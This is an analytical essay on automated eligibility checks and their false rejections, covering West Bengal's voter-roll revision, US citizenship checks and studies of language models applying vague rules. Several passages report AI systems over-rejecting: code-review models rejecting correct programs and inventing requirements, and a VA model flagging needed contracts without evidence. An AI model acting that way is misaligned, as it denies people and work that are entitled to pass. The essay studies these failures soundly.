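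In January 2026 officials delivered a notice to the family home of Amartya Sen, the Nobel prize-winning economist, who was 92 and abroad. The stated reason was that he was less than 15 years younger than one of his parents. According to Telegraph India's *15 or 19?*, his mother was 88 on the 2002 roll, when he was 69, so the gap was 19 years and he should have passed. The flag therefore seems to have come from a mistake in the data or its processing, not from the rule. ETV Bharat's *It's Confirmed! Nobel Laureate Amartya Sen Has Been Issued SIR Hearing Notice* (2026) reported that the Commission later said he need not attend a hearing in person.

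### How people reviewed the flags

| Stage | Voters |
|---|---|
| Flagged in mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million |
| Still flagged on 2 January 2026 | 9.5 million |
| Sent to judicial officers | 6.0 million |
| Kept on the roll by judicial officers | 3.3 million |
| Excluded by judicial officers | 2.7 million |

People removed most of the flags in the table, which at first sight supports the Commission. But even if every exclusion was right, only about one in five of the original flags was correct. This figure is approximate because some of the cases sent to judicial officers may have had other origins. The software made many errors, so it matters how well the reviewers could correct them.

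The Commission told the Supreme Court that no notices were automatic, and that the registration officer in each constituency signed them after "application of mind". The Reporters' Collective interviewed two of these officers, who with a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. Over an eight-hour day, one person signing 4,000 notices would have about seven seconds for each, and an officer sharing them with three deputies would have under half a minute. A senior official in the state's election office conceded that clicking to print notices in bulk might be a partial application of mind or none, and called it "a question of degree".

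Booth-level officers worked under these officers. Each handles the voters of one polling station and often knows the families. One estimated that half the voters summoned in his area would not have had to come if he had been allowed to decide. Another reported passing on every flag, even for a difference of one syllable: "I will not risk it." Officials had no written guidance on what evidence would clear a voter. An officer would have had to explain dropping a flag on someone who later proved to be an impostor, but nobody would have blamed him for sending one more notice.

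By 24 January the state had prepared more than 15 million summonses and delivered 9.5 million, and 3 million people had attended a hearing. The final roll was due three weeks later. On 20 February the Supreme Court, which saw a "trust deficit" between the Commission and the state government, assigned the undecided cases to serving and retired judges.

About 700 of these judicial officers took part, according to Financial Express' *5 months on, only 1 lakh of 38 lakh voter appeals disposed* (a lakh is 100,000), or about 900, according to Bar and Bench's *They can't vote this time but*. They had decided about 6 million cases by 16 April. If all of them had started on the day of the court's order and worked eight hours every day, they would have had three or four minutes per voter, and they probably had less.

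### The Commission's case

The Commission has a reasonable argument for revising the roll. Nobody had checked it name by name for more than twenty years, and many voters had died or moved in that time. The draft roll left out 5.8 million names before the judicial officers began work. The Supreme Court also upheld an earlier revision in the state of Bihar.

The defence of the flags rests on the judicial officers, who were independent of the Commission and excluded 45% of the voters whose cases reached them. If the flags had been random, the officers should have excluded far fewer. Retired High Court judges hear the appeals, and the Supreme Court told them to examine the complete record and the judicial officers' reasons. The Commission's local officials think the judicial officers were too lenient, since they have filed 1.61 million appeals against voters who stayed on the roll.

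But the 45% figure is only as reliable as the decisions behind it. Judicial officers had a few minutes per case and no published standard of proof, so an officer who excluded a voter may have found only that the voter's papers did not match. Lawyers for excluded voters told the court that many received no reasons. National Herald's *‘Logical discrepancies’ not upheld yet by Supreme Court* goes further and claims that the exclusions had no grounds or reasoned orders, though the newspaper has links to the Congress party, which opposes the revision.

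The legality of the process is also less settled than the Commission's counsel suggested. In October 2026 he told the Supreme Court that it had approved every stage. Justice Joymalya Bagchi replied that the Bihar revision had not used logical discrepancies, and that the court had allowed them in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement, according to Rediff's *Legality of 'logical discrepancy' in voter rolls not decided* (2026). The Commission itself had doubted such software in Bihar, telling the court that a program for finding duplicate voters gave variable results and that many of the suspected duplicates were different people.

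### Officers who ran an election and could not vote in it

The appeal tribunals opened on 13 April, ten days before voting began in the state election. The Supreme Court ordered that people could vote if they won an appeal by 21 April for the first round or by 27 April for the second. The tribunals restored 139 people in time for the first round and 1,468 for the second. Together they were about one in 1,700 of those excluded.

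On 24 April, 65 election duty officers asked the Supreme Court for help. The Commission had ordered them in writing to run polling stations, and the orders listed their voter card numbers, which were no longer valid. They had filed appeals on 5 April, according to The Wire. The court sent them back to the tribunals. Justice Bagchi accepted that they might not be able to vote in this election, but said the tribunals would protect "the more valuable right to remain on the rolls".

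For *Only 1,468 voters restored for Bengal's final phase rolls*, Biswas spoke to one of the officers, Ajijul Hoque, a 57-year-old teacher who had been in charge of polling stations since 1998 and was about to run another. He had lost his vote because his name did not match the 2002 roll. The Commission had evidently known who he was for nearly three decades, but its software was comparing two lists that did not include his service record.

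Appealing was even harder for people without a lawyer. Nasima Bibi left her village in Hooghly district before 6.30 one morning and spent more than 300 rupees travelling by rickshaw, train and bus to the tribunal, where staff turned her away at the door. When Krishna Sarkar tried to correct her entry, an official had her list her brother as her guardian in place of her late father. This created a new error, an impossible age gap between "parent" and child.

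A voter whose name a tribunal restores to the roll in August has still missed the April election. Appeals over benefits are different because the agency can at least pay the arrears.

### Why 91% is not the error rate

Official figures released under India's right-to-information law show that the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals by 7 August. In 75,443 of them (91%), the voter's name went on the roll, and in the other 7,339 it stayed off or was removed. Chatterjee's *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far* reports that 97.83% of appeals were still pending. In November, after a little over 100,000 decisions, a lawyer for the petitioners put the success rate at 93%.

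The tribunals did not hear a representative sample of the 2.7 million excluded voters, so their decisions don't establish that nine in ten of those voters were genuine. In the district results published by The Indian Express, South 24 Parganas and Hooghly account for more than half of the restored names. Murshidabad, on the border with Bangladesh, has about a fifth of all the appeals, but the tribunals had decided only 487 there, 434 of them in the voter's favour. The tribunals may also have begun with people who had clear documents, and they gave some groups, such as the election officers, an early hearing.

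People who appeal also differ from people who don't. Someone who was never entitled to vote has little reason to draw attention to herself, while a day labourer who is entitled may not be able to afford the trip. Those who didn't appeal could therefore include many ineligible people, many genuine voters or both. Finally, the August figures combined excluded voters' appeals with officials' appeals against voters who had stayed on the roll. When an official loses such an appeal, the voter's name remains, and the tribunal may have counted that as an inclusion.

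The sources also disagree on how many excluded voters appealed. In August Prasenjit Bose, a Congress politician who is challenging the revision in court, said that state officials had put the number at 0.7 million. *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters* (Jain, 2026) reported in September that the Commission's figure was 2.2 million. By the hearing on 23 November it was 2.22 million, out of a total of 3.83 million appeals. The Commission's figure is probably the better one because it is later and the Commission holds the files, but nobody has explained the gap. The Commission's figure also counts appeals rather than voters, and at least one voter filed two.

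Any estimate of the error depends heavily on which of these figures is used. The table is based on the assumptions that all 75,443 were excluded voters and that the tribunals decided correctly.

| Assumption about everyone else | Share of the 2.7 million wrongly excluded |
|---|---|
| No other excluded voter was eligible | 3% |
| 91% of 0.7 million appellants were eligible, and nobody else | 23% |
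| 91% of 2.22 million appellants were eligible, and nobody else | 75% |
| All whose appeals are undecided, or who never appealed, were eligible | Over 99% |

The two extremes are implausible, but the appeals alone cannot rule them out. The appeals do show that the judicial officers wrongly excluded tens of thousands of people after at least one earlier round of human review.

On 23 November the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear excluded voters' appeals first and put off the 1.61 million appeals against inclusions, Hindustan Times reported. The court gave priority to voters in Kolkata, where municipal elections were approaching, and asked the Commission to enlarge the tribunals. At their pace until August, about 710 decisions a day, the tribunals would take about 14 years to decide all the appeals, or about eight to decide only those from excluded voters.

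Justice Bagchi had explained this order in August, saying that wrongly including a name affects no individual right, whereas wrongly excluding one takes away a vote. In terms of the threshold rule, he was treating a false rejection as much more harmful than a false acceptance. Officials could object that every ineligible vote dilutes the eligible ones, even if nobody can identify a victim. That is a fair reason to hear their appeals eventually, but a weak reason to hear them first unless a contest is close enough for a few ineligible votes to change the result.

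### Letters to suspected non-citizens in the United States

American election officials use a similar procedure on a much smaller scale. SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) is a federal service built to check the immigration status of people who apply for benefits. In 2025 the government connected it to Social Security records and let states submit their voter rolls in bulk. A citizen who naturalised but never told the Social Security Administration can still be listed in its records as a noncitizen.

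Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE, and in October 2025 its secretary of state announced 2,724 potential non-citizens, or about one voter in 6,600. She sent the names to the counties to investigate. Travis County, which includes Austin, received 97, and The Texas Tribune reported that about a quarter of them had already shown proof of citizenship to the state agency that issues driving licences. In Boone County, Missouri, SAVE flagged 74 people, more than half of whom were citizens, according to a February 2026 investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. The county clerk became suspicious when she looked up the second name on the list and found a staff member's initials on the man's registration form. The staff member had helped him fill it in at his naturalisation ceremony.

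Boone County differed from West Bengal partly in the number of cases. A clerk with 74 names can pull every file, but a registration officer with 4,000 notices to sign that day can't. SAVE was apparently wrong about most of the people it flagged in Boone County, but the clerk could catch the errors before anyone lost a vote because she had the evidence in her own office and time to check it.

In Texas, a voter whose citizenship the county doubts gets a letter and has 30 days to send proof. If she doesn't reply, the county cancels her registration, though it will reinstate her if she produces the proof later. Like MiDAS in Michigan, this procedure counts a failure to reply as evidence against the person. Suppose a county writes to 100 people, 60 of them citizens, and 30 of the citizens reply with proof. The county cancels the other 70 registrations and may report that 70 of the 100 failed to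 prove their citizenship. But 30 of those 70 are citizens who had moved, mistook the letter for a scam or could not find a passport. The county doesn't see these mistakes because it confirms citizenship only for people who send proof, which is an example of selective labels.

*The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) provides rare evidence about people who don't answer notices. It examines Wisconsin voters whom the state suspected of having moved and who had not replied to a postcard. Wisconsin kept them on a special list at the polling station, and they could still vote if they confirmed that they lived at the old address. At least 4% did so, and voters from racial minorities were twice as likely to do so as white voters. The true error rate was higher, because the 4% excludes people who had not moved but did not vote. Even so, 4% is far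 below the share of mistakes in Boone County. Failing to reply seems to be much better evidence that someone has moved than it would be that someone is not a citizen, if most of the people flagged as noncitizens were citizens.

Federal law also gives more time to voters suspected of having moved. If a state writes to one and gets no reply, it generally has to wait through two federal general elections before removing her, and she stays on the roll if she votes in the meantime.

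Texas had tried a cruder citizenship check before. In January 2019 its acting secretary of state announced that about 95,000 registered voters had at some point told the driving-licence agency that they were not citizens. Many had since become citizens, but the agency had no reason to learn of it because licences last for years. Within days, officials acknowledged that roughly 25,000 names were on the list by mistake. Some counties had already sent letters demanding proof of citizenship. A federal judge halted removals from the voter rolls, and in April the state withdrew the list and agreed to pay $450,000 in legal costs.

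Under the settlement, Texas would flag only people who showed the agency foreign papers *after* they had registered to vote. Someone who was a foreigner in 2015 and registered in 2017 may well have become a citizen in between, but someone who registered in 2015 and showed a foreign passport in 2017 may not have been a citizen when they registered. The state already had both dates, so it needed no new data to make this distinction. The change came only after thousands of letters and a lawsuit.

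### How reviewers treat a machine's flag

*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for following a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to a little under 50%.

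Alon-Barkat and Busuioc got a different result with a task closer to office work. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), they ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other evidence that could contradict it. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told it came from a human expert. This suggests that people don't defer to a prediction merely because a computer made it, but it doesn't show that the participants judged well, since they may have deferred to both sources.

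A third piece of evidence comes from a real child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the risk software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even where overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. Staff had heard the call and could look up the family's history, so they had other information to check the score against.

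These results are compatible if reviewers catch errors when they have good evidence of their own and feel confident enough to use it. The hotline staff had both the evidence and the confidence, whereas a novice radiologist has the scan but lacks the confidence to use it.

Booth-level officers in West Bengal told reporters that the software was wrong about minor spelling differences, but they passed on its flags anyway. The usual account of automation bias, in which people defer to software because they trust it, doesn't fit them. They already distrusted the software, so training them to do so would not have helped. They needed permission to drop a flag and some assurance that a reasonable decision would not be held against them.

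### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Warning people before they lose anything has the best support. HMRC stopped payments to thousands of eligible families before notifying them, and in West Bengal the remedy came too late for nearly everyone with a disputed name who was entitled to vote in April. But a notice is little use if people lose their payments or votes before anyone can consider their replies. An election office can avoid this by keeping disputed names on the roll until appeals are decided, though some ineligible people may then vote. American states generally offer a compromise, the provisional ballot, which officials count only after confirming that the voter is eligible. With West Bengal's 2.7 million disputed names, provisional ballots would delay the result but preserve eligible people's votes.

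The evidence also supports making the agency search its own files before it asks the citizen for anything. This worked in Boone County, and HMRC's payroll check cleared people in the same way. The Commission, by contrast, asked Ajijul Hoque to prove himself even though it had been employing him at elections since 1998. If an agency has searched its files without success, it has good reason to ask the citizen for documents it doesn't hold, such as her passport.

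The evidence that giving reasons helps is thinner, though the Sen case suggests it does. His notice stated the exact ground, an age gap under 15 years, and a newspaper could refute it by calculating the gap from the old roll. The election officers' lawyer complained that many of the officers had nothing comparable to refute. Hindustan Times' *‘Notices going almost mechanically’* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Supreme Court asked whether voters in Delhi were being told which documents would settle the matter. The revision had flagged more than 3.3 million voters there. An agency could easily test whether reasons help by sending half of its notices with the specific discrepancy and a list of the documents that would resolve it, sending the other half in the usual wording, and counting how many genuine people cleared themselves in each group.

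The few minutes available to the judicial officers look clearly inadequate, but nobody has measured how much time would be enough. An agency could find out by adding the files of several hundred people it has already verified to the ordinary queue, without telling the reviewers, and varying the time they get for each file. If reviewers with three minutes reject 30% of these people and reviewers with twenty minutes reject 5%, the agency can work out how many staff it needs. If both groups reject 30%, the reviewers lack evidence rather than time, and more staff would not reduce the errors.

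The largest unknown in West Bengal is still how many of the 2.7 million were genuine. The tribunals could learn part of the answer at almost no cost by choosing some of their next cases at random within each district. In Murshidabad, a thousand decisions on randomly chosen cases would be enough to estimate the share of appeals that succeed to within about three percentage points. To learn about the people who never appealed, officials would have to draw a separate random sample and visit them at home.

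## Can a language model be given the vague criterion itself?

In most of the checks described so far, someone turned a criterion into a list of signs or a rule about records. A council could now skip that step by giving a language model each applicant's papers and the instruction "admit true residents".

A language model is attractive because it could consider more than the four signs the program was limited to in the invented town. It could read a letter from the lodger's landlady or an appointment card from the local surgery, even though nobody had thought to list them. It could prompt the woman who is nursing her father to explain why her credit file shows another address, and take her answer into account. It could also consider what the service is for, since a man who sleeps in the town four nights a week should perhaps get a parking permit there but not a vote. Good hearing officers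 already work this way, but those in West Bengal had only a few minutes for each voter, whereas a model can read a long file in seconds.

But a model given this instruction still needs a definition. When it admits one person and turns away another, it is applying a definition that nobody at the council has seen. Roberto Morales, the boy who lived with his sister in Texas to go to school, was a resident under one legal meaning of the word and not under another. A model with no further guidance has to pick one, and it may pick the other for the next applicant. The engineers' list of four signs was a bad definition, but a rejected resident could read it and complain.

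If a model accepts any kind of evidence, people will also send it forgeries of all kinds. The second-home owner can write a moving letter too, or have a model write one.

### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and, around it, a *penumbra* of cases about which competent speakers can disagree. *Speaking of Language* (2026) gives a skateboard as an example, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives an ambulance. An official who has to deal with the ambulance must decide for herself, probably by thinking about why the park has the rule, because the word "vehicle" doesn't settle the case.

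The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied that purpose matters even in the core. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is far from clear that the ban was meant to stop them.

"Resident" has a core and a penumbra too. The lodger is in the core because he has lived in the town for years, as any neighbour would confirm, but the evidence for it is poor. Morales was in the penumbra, although the facts about him were clear. A model that can read a landlady's letter might well help the lodger without settling what the word means, but better reading would not have decided Morales's case.

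### Wording and purpose

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) gives the best evidence that models can apply a rule roughly as people do. The first experiment used four rules, one of them a ban on vehicles in a park. For each rule, the researchers wrote cases in which its wording and purpose agree and cases in which they conflict. For instance, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb its customers. Bringing in a blind man's guide dog breaks the wording but not the purpose, while bringing in a badly behaved monkey defeats the purpose without breaking the wording. The researchers asked 115 people, and 240 separate runs of each of four models, how far they agreed that the person in each case had broken the rule.

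Wording and purpose both affected the ratings given by the people and by every model. The models might have been repeating published answers, so the researchers also wrote new cases after the models' training data ended. The people and all four models gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new cases, which nobody had predicted. Across five experiments with 13 models, the sensitivity to wording and purpose persisted when the researchers changed the instructions and the rating scale.

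Human ratings of the same case had a standard deviation of 1.16. Those of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had about half that, even after the researchers tuned each model's randomness to match the human spread. A council using one model would therefore tend to get a single answer on cases that would divide people. When the researchers increased the amount of reasoning, most models showed no detectable change, but GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 leaned further towards purpose. With some models, then, a council could change who counts as a resident by changing a setting it would probably not consider part of the definition.

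### How often models disagree

American judges have already consulted models about disputed words. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 such insurance disputes, wording each question in nine ways that should not change the verdict. One version changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", and another asked whether the person was *not* covered. A model gave the same verdict all nine times in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

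That poor result came from a harsh test. One of the nine wordings asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which confuses people as well. Most of the models were small or old, and some had no training in following instructions. GPT-4, the strongest of them, gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. On the plainest wording, its answers predicted the majority view of human respondents 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered", though the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off. Early results summarised in *Speaking of Language* also suggest that leading models are less sensitive to the framing of a question than small ones, though the leading models still give some implausible answers.

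A council also has to choose a model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that choice matters. The researchers took 56 principles that the AI company Anthropic had written for its Claude models and rephrased them as rules, such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the AI's replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On two rules, this happened in over 85% of conversations. One of those two concerned equality and fair treatment, which an eligibility official might also have to apply.

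Counting a disagreement whenever at least one of five models differs is a demanding standard. If each model independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time, all five would agree only half the time. By the same calculation, 85% disagreement means each model gives the usual answer about 68% of the time. So for most of these rules two models would agree more often than not, but an applicant's result could still depend on which model the council had bought.

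He and colleagues found two ways to reduce the disagreement. They took the five rules with the most disagreement and told every model to interpret them by the same method, such as reading them narrowly or broadly, chosen from 12 adapted from those judges use. This generally helped, though the best method depended on the rule. They also had a program reword five vague rules until one model gave nearly the same answer whichever of the 12 methods it used. "Your response must discourage and oppose torture" became, in part, "must not promote or condone torture", and the average disagreement score fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

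Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in that revision. But a reply about baking bread neither promotes nor discourages torture, so it clearly passes the new rule and arguably fails the old one. The rewording may have produced agreement partly by making the rule easier to satisfy. He and colleagues accept that consistent judgments won't necessarily match what the rule's author intended. In the invented town, the council could get perfect agreement by replacing "true resident" with "appears on the electoral roll", but that would exclude the lodger again.

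### One rule among many

Real eligibility manuals contain many rules, and *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of rules a model sees also affects its verdict. The study had six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judge 500 conversations against a simplified set of 57 rules that OpenAI had written for its own models, answering yes, no or unsure. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and an AI replied that it generally was. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules.

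The researchers compared each model's verdict on a whole set of rules with its verdicts on the same rules taken one at a time. The two conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. The model was almost always more lenient when given the rules together.

Arithmetic may explain part of that rise. If a model wrongly found a violation in 1% of separate judgments, 57 judgments would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations. But arithmetic can't explain all of it, because the models also changed their verdicts on individual rules. The experiment doesn't show which verdicts were right. Several of the rules whose verdicts changed most were about style, such as "be creative", and a model that ignores those when judging a sensible answer about medicine may be applying the rules well as a whole. If a council put its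 residence rule into a long manual, that could change who passes, even if nobody edited the rule. Making the models go through the rules one by one reduced the conflicts for three of the six and increased them for two.

### When the answer never changes

An official may not discover that her instruction is vague by putting the same case to a model ten times and looking for differences. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models programming tasks with necessary details missing, so that more than one program would have been a reasonable answer. All ten of a model's attempts behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the set of tasks. On those tasks, the model followed one reading every time, and nothing in its answers showed that there were others.

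A model given a vague criterion may supply a different definition each time, or it may supply the same one every time. The second problem is harder to notice, and the consistency looks reassuring. Ten identical refusals of Morales would show the council that the model has a definition, but not whether the council would approve of it.

Even if a model interprets a vague criterion consistently, it may do so only until the supplier changes the software. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested models on 60 requirements across three tasks and left some of them out of the instructions. The models often guessed the missing requirements, but inconsistently, and their performance was more likely to get worse on guessed requirements than on stated ones when the model was updated. Putting all the requirements into one prompt also made performance worse, because the models handled long instructions badly.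 A council therefore can't simply write a longer prompt, though newer models may handle length better.

### Models that check other people's work

Computer code is useful for studying false rejections because a programmer can run a program to find out whether it works. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models a written requirement and a correct program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each program was the equivalent of a genuine user, so any rejection was false. They used more than 700 tasks from three standard collections and varied what else they asked the model to do. These are the results for one collection, HumanEval.

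| What the prompt asked for | Correct programs rejected by GPT-4o | By Gemini 2.0 Flash | By Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 47.6% | 40.9% | 22.0% |
| Yes or no, with an explanation | 78.0% | 43.3% | 30.5% |
| The same, with a repair if the answer was no | 89.0% | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| A comparison of what the program does with what it should do | 14.6% | 26.2% | 22.0% |

Every model judged these programs more strictly when asked for reasons and repairs. Jin and Chen think that asking a model to explain and fix a fault biases it toward finding one. The last prompt did not ask for a repair and had the model describe the requirement and the program separately before comparing them. This helped in most of their tests.

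This experiment contained no faulty programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored perfectly. A larger study by the same two researchers, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), corrected that by pairing each correct program with a broken one, and tested five models. With the longest prompt instead of the shortest, GPT-4o accepted 4 fewer broken programs on HumanEval but rejected 77 more correct ones. By the threshold rule, the longest prompt is better only if a false acceptance does more than 19 times as much harm as a false rejection. The change in the prompt's wording had moved the threshold, although nobody had chosen one.

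The later study also examined the explanations for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the stated reason was that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example on which the program would fail. In 14%, the model had added a requirement that wasn't in the text. An official might likewise add a requirement by asking a lodger for a lease that no rule mentions.

The exact rates deserve little trust. On the shortest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval programs in the first study and 26.2% in the second, and newer models presumably read code better than the ones tested. The direction of the effect is a more useful warning, because a council that wants to give people reasons for a refusal would naturally ask the model to explain each one. It would be safer to ask for the decision first, then the explanation in a separate step, and to test both prompts.

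Jin and Chen's most effective remedy was to check the model's rejections against outside evidence. Whenever the model rejected a program and offered a repair, they ran both versions on tests, and overruled the rejection if the original passed and the repair had changed nothing or made things worse. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, though false acceptances rose slightly for most models. In a residence check, the nearest equivalent is to phone the landlady to confirm that the applicant lives there.

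### "Munchable" contracts

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave a language model a vague criterion to apply in real decisions about contracts. The case shows how such an instruction can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model would misjudge an applicant, because the model wasn't judging people.

President Trump had ordered agencies to review their contracts, and the VA had 30 days to do so. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with DOGE, wrote a program that used a language model to identify "munchable" contracts, meaning ones the VA could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and the prompts. The main test was whether a contract directly supported patient care, and the prompt left terms such as "core medical/benefits" and "necessary consultant" undefined. The model flagged contracts for internet service, and its output described connectivity as "multiple layers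 removed" from clinical care. That is defensible on a strict reading of "directly", but a hospital can't do without internet service.

Another contract paid for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The wording was probably good enough, but the model lacked evidence. The program gave it only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. The model recorded every detail of the contract as "not found" and flagged it anyway, partly because it had no evidence of direct clinical support. Michigan's fraud system treated an unanswered questionnaire similarly. An instruction to report "not enough information" might have kept the model from flagging the lift contract, though it wouldn't have helped with the internet contracts.

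The prompt also contained corrections from earlier runs. ProPublica found that all of them were for contracts the model had failed to flag, and none for contracts it had flagged by mistake. Feedback like that would lead even a careful model to flag more contracts over time.

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He said he had known others would vet the list before anyone cancelled a contract, and that VA staff later corrected errors in the contract values. The department called its use of AI "a commonsense precedent". ProPublica's examples were the ones experts found striking, so they don't establish an overall error rate. A better model given the whole contract would surely have done better, but somebody would still have had to tell it whether the internet counts as patient care.

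### Adults and security researchers

AI companies apply vague criteria to their own users. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a model that predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The company said the model uses signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active and the owner's stated age. Adults it mistakes for minors can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

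"Adult" has a fairly precise meaning because the law sets an age, so nearly every mistake here comes from the evidence used to judge how old someone is. For example, a night-shift nurse may use the service at the same hours as a teenager who stays up late. The selfie gives the nurse another way to prove her age, but it has the same problems as other face checks, and a blind user may need help taking it. As with the appeals in West Bengal, counting successful selfies would not show how many adults the model had misjudged, because some of them would never send one.

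A "legitimate security researcher" is much harder to define. Code that exploits a flaw can help a company test its defences or help a criminal get through them, and the request may read the same in both cases. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that let individuals verify their identity to use its models for defensive work. Companies could apply on behalf of whole teams, and researchers who needed fewer restrictions could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

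An identity check establishes who somebody is, which makes misuse easier to punish, but it doesn't show what they intend to do. An application from an employer is a reasonable proxy for good intentions, but it leaves out the hobbyist who looks for flaws at weekends and reports them. Like the lodger, she has a genuine claim and nobody to sign for her. She may also be a borderline case, depending on whether the company means "researcher" as a job or as an activity. To find out how many people like her it turns away, a company would have to follow up refused applications and separately count the permitted requests that its models wrongly block.

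### Giving officials and models the same cases

None of these experiments gave models and trained officials the same one-line criterion and checked both against known answers on eligibility. The closest is *Street-Level AI* (2025), which tested whether general-purpose models could decide who should have priority for help with homelessness. The models' judgments were not consistent with one another or with the official scoring systems, and they predicted caseworkers' real decisions poorly. These results count against letting models make such decisions. But neither the scores nor the caseworkers' decisions are known to be right, so a model that disagreed with both could in principle have been more accurate.

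A council could run a more decisive test with 600 files. Four hundred would come from people it already knew were genuine, many of them with thin records, and 100 from known impostors, some of whom had written their letters for a model to read. The last 100 would be disputed cases like Morales's. The council would give several models and a group of trained officials the instruction "admit true residents", and they could admit, reject, ask a question or refer the case. It would run each file through the models several times with the wording slightly changed.

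A model that referred everybody would make no mistakes itself, so its score should include the mistakes officials make on the cases it refers. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 8 of the 400 genuine residents and refers another 60 to an official, who spends an hour on each and wrongly rejects 3. The total is then 11 false rejections. If officials working without the model, in their usual few minutes per case, would wrongly reject 24 of the 400, the council should prefer the model with referrals, provided that it admits no more impostors and the council can spare 60 hours of an official's time.

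The council can measure how far its officials split on each disputed file, even though there is no right answer to score against. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes the formula 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the average answer, counting yes as 1, no as 0 and undecided as 0.5. If all ten officials would admit the lodger, his case scores 0. If two would admit a woman who spends only her summers in the town and eight would not, her case scores 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. An even split over Morales scores 1, and so would ten undecided answers.

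The council would then have to decide the high-scoring cases itself. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends adding such human decisions to the written principles that AI systems follow, much as courts add precedents to statutes. After ruling on Morales, the council could run the test again on new cases like his and see whether the models follow its ruling. If they refer such cases before the ruling and follow it afterwards, that would strongly support giving them the vague criterion. If some models had been confidently admitting such boys before the ruling while others confidently refused them, the council would know that its choice of supplier had determined which definition was applied.
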